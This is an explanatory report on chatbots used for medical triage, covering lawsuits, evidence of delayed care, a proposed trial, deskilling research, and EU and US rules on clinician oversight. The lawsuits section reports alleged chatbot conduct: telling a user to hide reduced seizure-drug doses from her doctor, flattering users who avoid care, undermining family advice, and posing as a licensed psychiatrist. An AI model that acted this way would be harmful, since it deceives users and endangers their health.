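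A second medical lawsuit followed on October 27, 2026. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days. She died on February 12, 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The parents also allege that the chatbot told her not to mention her reduced doses at a doctor's appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed them, according to IBTimes UK. These allegations are also unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said she had used an older version and that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

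If the allegations are true, Wan, unlike Winters, went to her appointment, but the doctor could not catch the mistake because Wan had been told to hide it. A survey that records only whether people still saw a provider would count her among those for whom nothing went wrong.

### How reassurance might keep someone at home

The lawsuits and surveys suggest a plausible sequence of events. There is some evidence for each step, but none comes from a study that followed the same people from start to finish.

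People often ask a chatbot because they would rather not see a doctor. The assistant principal interviewed by PBS News sometimes works 70 hours a week and said she doesn't have time for a doctor when something feels minor. In the surveys, people wanted to avoid a cost, a wait or an embarrassing conversation, and 21% of recent users in the United States had felt dismissed by a provider. They may ask a question that invites the answer they want. Even in the Oxford trial, where participants had no personal stake in the answer, some asked only whether their symptoms could be due to stress.

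A physician can also hope that a patient isn't seriously ill, especially at the end of a shift, but can still look at the patient and ask whatever they like. A chatbot has only the information the user chooses to type, and the user can leave out a frightening detail without being dishonest.

A long conversation can then make each new symptom seem less important. Winters's groin pain became part of a "long story" that he and ChatGPT had been putting together for months. The complaint links this to the chatbot's memory, which OpenAI expanded in April 2025 so that ChatGPT could automatically draw on earlier conversations. In principle, memory should help with triage, because a record of five weeks of dizziness is useful, but it becomes dangerous when it preserves the first explanation along with the facts.

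The experimental evidence for this step is indirect. A relative's dismissive remark changed Claude Opus 4.6's advice on one emergency vignette, and in the simulated triage conversations of Srirag and colleagues, further turns brought no clear improvement. But those conversations lasted only about 20 turns, and none of the vignette tests covered weeks of messages about a slowly worsening illness, the situation in which Winters says he was harmed.

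Agreeable replies make users less likely to reconsider. Critics said GPT-4o agreed with its users too readily, and the messages in the complaint are consistent with that. In them, ChatGPT praises Winters for staying home and describes his fear as something to overcome. In one, it wrote that fear "feels like wisdom right now" but might only be his nervous system rehearsing the worst case. This advice is reasonable for someone with panic attacks but terrible for someone with a clot, so a chatbot needs to establish which the user has. The trial by Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers are poor at noticing the difference themselves.

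People don't seem to need strong trust in AI health information to skip care because of it. Only 4% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey strongly trusted its accuracy, and about a third distrusted it, yet 14% skipped a visit because of it. A person who half believes an answer may still act on it if that only means staying home.

In the last part of the sequence, nobody checks what happened to the user. A GP who decides that a headache can wait will usually say what to look out for and when to come back, and the next doctor can see what happened in the patient's record. Many chatbots give the same instructions, but they don't detect when the user fails to return, and a user who never writes again may have recovered or may have had a hemorrhage.

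Family and friends can do some of this checking. Winters's wife is a registered nurse, and his congregation wanted him to see a doctor. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT undermined them, for instance by telling him the day after the embolism that his wife's opinion about rehabilitation "may not be safe for your unique situation". By then he was in hospital, and other people were making sure he was treated.

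Chatbots can also lead people to seek care. A chatbot may tell someone hoping for reassurance to go to the emergency department, and the British survey suggests that chatbots recommend professional care quite often. An anxious person may get frightening answers and make unnecessary visits. Agreeable replies could encourage that person just as they allegedly encouraged Winters.

### What people do after the advice

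There is much less evidence about actual visits than about advice. In the most direct result, from the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, about half of the people whom a rule-based tool told to seek emergency care did not go within two days. Some of the people told to wait presumably ignore the advice too, which would protect them from some of the tool's errors.

Google's Boston study of AMIE can't show whether a chatbot discourages people from seeking care, because its patients already had appointments. The comparison of Danish telephone lines can't show this either, because it measured how well professionals judged the calls.

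National figures can miss visits that people skip after a chatbot's reassurance. About 80% of US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about 30% who had asked an AI tool. PBS News concludes that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, which is surely right for most people. But the 80% includes anyone who saw a doctor about a knee in January and then skipped a visit for chest pain in June because a chatbot reassured them. In the worked example, 5,800 of 10,000 people still seek care whether the chatbot helps more people than it harms or the reverse.

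### A study that would measure displacement

To measure how often people skip care because of a chatbot, researchers would need to know what people would have done without it, what they did after using it, and whether they needed care. Researchers could learn all three from a randomised trial.

1. Recruit people when they have a new symptom and have not yet decided what to do, for example through a health app or the website where they would book a visit.
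2. Before they get any advice, ask what they would do if they had none, and record the answer.
3. Randomly assign them to a chatbot, a nurse on the telephone, or whatever they would normally use.
4. Follow their medical records for 30 days, and contact those who have no visit on record.
5. Have clinicians who don't know the groups decide who needed care and how soon. They should examine a random sample of those who stayed home, because the records will be blank for exactly the people who matter most.

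The main result would be the share of people needing urgent care who got it late. The researchers would count unnecessary visits separately. Step 2 would also show whose plans changed and in which direction, so they could fill in all four rows of the table above.

Suppose that 3% of participants need urgent care, and that 10% of these people get it late without a chatbot and 15% with one. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, the number of people needing urgent care in each group would have to be about

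$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.10(0.90)+0.15(0.85)\right]}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

At 3% of participants, that means about 23,000 people per group, or 46,000 for two groups. A trial of that size would be large but possible. Google enrolled nearly 14,000 people in *SymptomAI* through an app they already had.

Keeping participants safe would be harder. Researchers who can see that a chatbot has told someone with a stroke to lie down can't ethically wait 30 days to find out what happens. A clinician would have to read the chats and step in, but the more often that happens, the less the trial measures what happens to people alone with a chatbot. One compromise is to count each intervention as a probable delay in care and have a second clinician judge how dangerous the delay would have been.

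Companies that run chatbots could learn something from past conversations. When Xiao and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 the same questions twice, about 6% got answers that led to different actions. For those questions, whether a user is told "go today" or "wait and see" is partly luck. Researchers could resubmit each message many times to find the ones where the advice varies, then compare the medical records of users who happened to get different answers to equally ambiguous messages. They would learn little this way about cases in which the chatbot is consistently wrong. They would also need users' permission to link conversations to medical records. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 77% of US adults said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, though 41% of those who use AI for health had already uploaded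 some.

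## Arguments and laws on requiring a clinician's approval

Even if a trial like that found that a chatbot delays urgent care no more often than a telephone nurse does, people could still disagree about whether a clinician should have to approve the chatbot's advice. A clinician offers patients several things that accuracy figures don't measure.

### What a clinician offers besides a second answer

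If a nurse or physician wrongly tells a patient to wait, the patient can demand an explanation, complain to a licensing board or sue, and the clinician could lose their license. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's maker is answerable in the same way, and Winters's lawsuit may test this.

A clinician can also examine the patient, but this supports an approval rule only if the person who approves the advice does the examination. The physicians who oversaw Google's g-AMIE did not examine patients.

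Patients often need someone to act on advice as well as give it. A physician can order the scan, phone the emergency department before the patient arrives, or prescribe the antibiotic that makes it safe to wait until Monday. Arguably, physicians have this advantage mostly because software isn't permitted to do the same things. Utah already lets software renew some prescriptions, and a health service could let software book appointments too.

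Finally, a clinician can check on the patient the next day. Software could do part of this better than most clinics, because it can message every patient. But when a patient with a headache doesn't answer, somebody has to decide whether to send help.

An approver who only reads a summary and presses a button provides little of this beyond accountability, and critics doubt even that.

### When approval becomes a formality

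Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the checking required. The policies still make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the blame falls on the frontline worker instead of on those who built or bought it. In a *Financial Times* article summarised by the Ford School (2025), Green points out that overseers have many cases and little time.

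A nurse might approve 90 recommendations in a shift, including one that wrongly tells a patient with a blood clot to wait. Her name is on the record. Both the software company and the hospital can point out that she had the final say, even though the hospital gave her four minutes per case and no way to reach the patient.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current US proposals for AI in government, and questions the assumption that it preserves accountability.

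The best reply to Green is that removing the reviewer doesn't make the software company answerable. A consumer chatbot's terms of service leave the risk with the user, who is less able than a nurse to notice a mistake. Green's argument was also about government algorithms, and some clinical reviewers do catch factual errors, as g-AMIE's overseers did.

Green proposes making institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A clinic could get such evidence by adding known errors to its reviewers' queue, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trials, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, their approval protects the clinic more than patients.

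### How many clinicians it would take

The most practical objection to requiring a clinician's approval is the time it takes reviewers. The following example shows how much time different rules would take. All its numbers are assumptions, some taken from earlier examples.

- A service handles 10,000 cases a day, and 200 of them are emergencies. The model tells 20 of the emergencies to wait and sends 1,960 other people to the emergency department needlessly.
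- A review takes four minutes, and a clinician spends six hours of each shift reviewing, which makes 90 cases.
- Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong answers they see and spoil 4% of the right ones.
- The model marks 10% of its "wait" answers as uncertain. If the marking is good, these include half of the missed emergencies. If it is no better than chance, they include a tenth.

| Answers a clinician reviews | Clinicians needed each day | Emergencies still told to wait | Needless emergency visits |
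|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 1,960 |
| All 10,000 | 112 | 15 | 1,098 |
| Only "go now" | 24 | 27 | 784 |
| Only "wait" | 88 | 8 | 2,274 |
| Only uncertain "wait", good marking | 9 | 14 | 1,991 |
| Only uncertain "wait", chance marking | 9 | 19 | 1,991 |
| "Go now" and uncertain "wait", good marking | 33 | 21 | 815 |

In this example, having clinicians check only the cases that the model classified as urgent increases the number of missed emergencies from 20 to 27. Reviewers never see the 20 emergencies classified as non-urgent, and they wrongly downgrade 7 of the 180 classified as urgent. The checks also avoid 1,176 needless visits, or about 160 for each additional missed emergency. That could be a reasonable trade for a very crowded hospital, but it doesn't make triage safer.

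Having clinicians review only the "wait" answers misses the fewest emergencies. It also avoids delays for the sickest patients, because the software can immediately send someone with crushing chest pain advice to call an ambulance and hold back only reassurance until a clinician has read it. This approach requires 88 clinicians a day and leads to more needless visits than no review.

Reviewing only the uncertain "wait" answers takes a tenth of that staff and works well if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings would put it close to the "chance" row. Selective review misses the cases in which the model is wrong but highly confident, including those in which the software never asked about the important symptom and so has no conflicting facts to lower its confidence.

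A service could look for such cases by also reviewing a random 5% of the "wait" answers that the model did not mark. If the model marks answers well, this would take four more clinicians, and they would see about one missed emergency every two days. The service could then estimate the miss rate over several months, but the reviews would protect very few patients in the meantime.

The numbers are much larger for a general chatbot. KIOS reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. If one in 40 of them asks whether to seek care, reviewing those million cases would take about 11,100 clinicians a day. If each worked 220 shifts a year, OpenAI would have to employ about 18,400. It would more likely charge for the answers or refuse to give them, and either would leave some people without advice.

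### People who have nobody to ask

Robert Wachter, a San Francisco physician, considers chatbots better than nothing and thinks critics compare them with care many people can't get. In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, he says the alternative is often "either bad or nothing". He accepts that chatbots will sometimes cause harm, but told Axios that "the status quo is dangerous" too (*The era of Doctor AI is already here*, 2026).

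Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to COVID-19 under President Biden, told Axios that it is "absurd" to require these tools to be as good as a physician when they are so much more convenient. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that the fair comparison is with no care at all.

Adam Rodman, the Harvard physician who worked on the Boston emergency records study, disagrees about triage in particular. According to KIOS, he discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies and thinks the best time to use it is just before or after seeing a doctor. This is sensible advice for people who have an appointment, but Wachter is mostly concerned with people who don't have one.

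*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, argues that chatbots can't triage safely while they passively accept incomplete information, and that they need to get much better at asking questions. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that developers can partly fix this, at least for diagnosis.

Wachter's argument applies only to people who would otherwise have had no help, and this is its main weakness. Chatbots also answer people who have a doctor and would otherwise have gone to see them. For someone with insurance and a persistent lump, false reassurance from a chatbot could replace an appointment the following week. Even people without a doctor usually have a search engine, and participants in the Oxford trial chose a service about as well with one as with a chatbot.

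So the access argument is strong against forcing every home chatbot to wait for a clinician, but weak against requiring approval in a clinic, where a clinician is already available. Accepting chatbots as "better than nothing" may also give governments less reason to provide better care. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* treats the growing reliance on chatbots as a sign that access to care has failed.

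### Whether reviewers keep their skills

If a rule relies on clinicians to catch errors, they need to stay good at the task while software does most of it. The most cited evidence that their skills may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

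Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when the software was off, the rate was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Wachter, who is enthusiastic about chatbots, also told Scientific American that the results suggest even highly skilled professionals may get worse as they come to depend on AI.

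There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole drop. The study randomly assigned later patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, but it could not randomize who was examined before or after AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, midway through the study. The centers then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. This is hard to check because the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of the cases without AI.

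The results with AI fit this explanation. Doctors using it in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently. They suggest that some of those trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at finding adenomas without it.

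There are other reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change. The five female doctors' rate fell by 15.1 points and the 14 male doctors' by only 2.9, and nobody has explained the difference. The centers with the highest rates at the start fell the most, as would be expected if some of those rates were high by chance. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have been the most direct sign of less careful work.

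There is also some evidence against the idea. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such software keep learning.

Triage is very different from colonoscopy, since a colonoscopist searches a moving image for something small, while a triage nurse questions a person and weighs the answers. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the Polish result, if real, may reflect attention more than ability. But a nurse who has stopped paying close attention would still miss emergencies. If a model errs on 5% of cases and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, their review does net harm once they change more than 3.2% of the model's right answers to wrong ones. If their correction rate fell to 47%, about the same relative drop as in Poland, that limit would fall to 2.5%.

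Nobody seems to have measured this in triage. A hospital could measure it by switching the model off on randomly chosen shifts from the first day and tracking how nurses' unaided triage changes over a year or two. These shifts would also give the nurses regular practice.

### Rules for hospitals and clinics

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest ordinary requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these as including systems for classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients. The requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. According to the Act's *Article 6*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products such as medical devices.

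The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that decides which emergency department patients go first as high-risk, along with a chatbot that judges urgency for an emergency mental health service. Software that only schedules medical appointments is not high-risk. A program that only alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue is high-risk, even though a person decides what to do. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), therefore warns developers that adding a clinician's review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version may differ.

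Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. It does not require anyone to approve each triage decision. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, it generally does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the legislators could have written an approval rule for triage but chose not to.

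In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, to be exempt, the software must, among other conditions, be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation. The guideline-based triage system that Janiszewski and colleagues built would seem to fit this condition better than an ordinary chatbot. But software can meet the condition even if a busy nurse never checks the basis for its recommendations.

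The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't first ask for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the document doesn't mention AI specifically. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that such guidance isn't legally enforceable, but it shows companies how the agency currently reads the law.

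California comes closest to requiring a clinician's judgment. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a new law, AB 1979, requires licensed providers to exercise independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care, and bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions on its own. An older law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), covers health insurers instead, and prevents them from letting an algorithm alone deny treatment as medically unnecessary.

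Utah is testing the opposite approach, in which software that performs well can operate without full review. The state has worked with the company Doctronic since late 2025 on AI-generated prescriptions for chronic conditions. In March 2026 it agreed to a one-year pilot in which a chatbot from Legion Health authorises refills of psychiatric drugs. It announced three more pilots on October 13, including one by August AI for refills of maintenance drugs that stable adults already take.

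In another of the new pilots, Nolla Health's software prescribes topical acne medication. Physicians review every prescription in the first phase but may check as few as 10% in the last. For the software to move to the next phase, its decisions must match theirs 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", apparently a reason not to prescribe. The pilot agreements suspend only certain Utah licensing rules. They don't shield anyone from malpractice claims or lower the standard of care.

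The Utah approach makes the amount of review depend on results, which Green would presumably welcome. But 95% agreement would be a poor test for triage. If 2% of patients have an emergency, a model that never recognised one could still agree with physicians 98% of the time. The rule about hard stops matters more, but its value depends on how many hard stops come up. If the software misses none of 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The test also measures the software, so it can't show whether the physicians' review catches errors.

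Lawyers are starting to distinguish real review from a formality. The law firm Holland & Knight warns companies that a review may offer little protection if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation.

### Rules for a chatbot used at home

None of these laws clearly requires a clinician to approve what a general chatbot tells someone at home, though some limit the chatbot in other ways.

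Under the EU's draft guidelines, the classification depends on what the company intends the system for. Annex III covers emergency triage, and most of the Commission's examples are systems used inside a hospital or an emergency service, so a general chatbot probably falls outside it. That argument would be weaker for a company that advertised its chatbot as a way to decide whether to call an ambulance. Osborne Clarke read the draft as counting foreseeable uses as intended unless the company excludes them in its documentation, advertising and terms of service.

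The FDA's exemption for decision support covers only software that advises professionals, so a chatbot for patients can't rely on it. Whether such a chatbot counts as a medical device also depends on its intended use, and OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

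In a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA suggests judging medical devices that use generative AI by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also considers evaluating them somewhat as hospitals check physicians' credentials. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less of an instruction. It also notes that a long conversation can drift from giving information to telling the patient what to do.

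National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* cites advice on whether to seek emergency care as an example of an output with potentially serious consequences, and adds that patients may rely on an answer more heavily than professionals do. If the FDA adopted this view, it would examine a home triage chatbot more strictly than the same model advising a nurse. For now, the paper creates no new requirements. It drew hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and the FDA intends to issue formal guidance later.

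California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots used at home only if they pose as licensed health professionals. Wrongly telling someone to stay in bed doesn't by itself break this rule. AB 1979 may go further because it treats companies that offer consumer "health care chatbots" as providers under the state's medical confidentiality law, which could cover a product such as ChatGPT Health. AI may not perform a "licensed clinical function" on its own, and a court may have to decide whether telling someone that a headache can wait is such a function. Utah's agreements cover only the companies that signed them.

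Medical licensing boards can also act against chatbots under older laws. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's board filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot named Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented license number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the complaint the first such action by a state medical board.

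ChatGPT doesn't normally claim to have a license, so the more important question for home triage is whether the advice itself can count as practicing medicine. David Rosenthal, who was hospitalised with mental health problems after using ChatGPT, argues that it can in a San Francisco lawsuit, according to Lebanon24's *تشات جي بي تي في مواجهة القضاء... اتهامات بتقديم نصائح طبية خطيرة*. He alleges that the chatbot advised him on doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his prescriptions. OpenAI replies that its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, but acknowledges that people still use it for health information. If the court sides with Rosenthal, companies may have to have a licensed clinician approve such advice or stop giving it in California.
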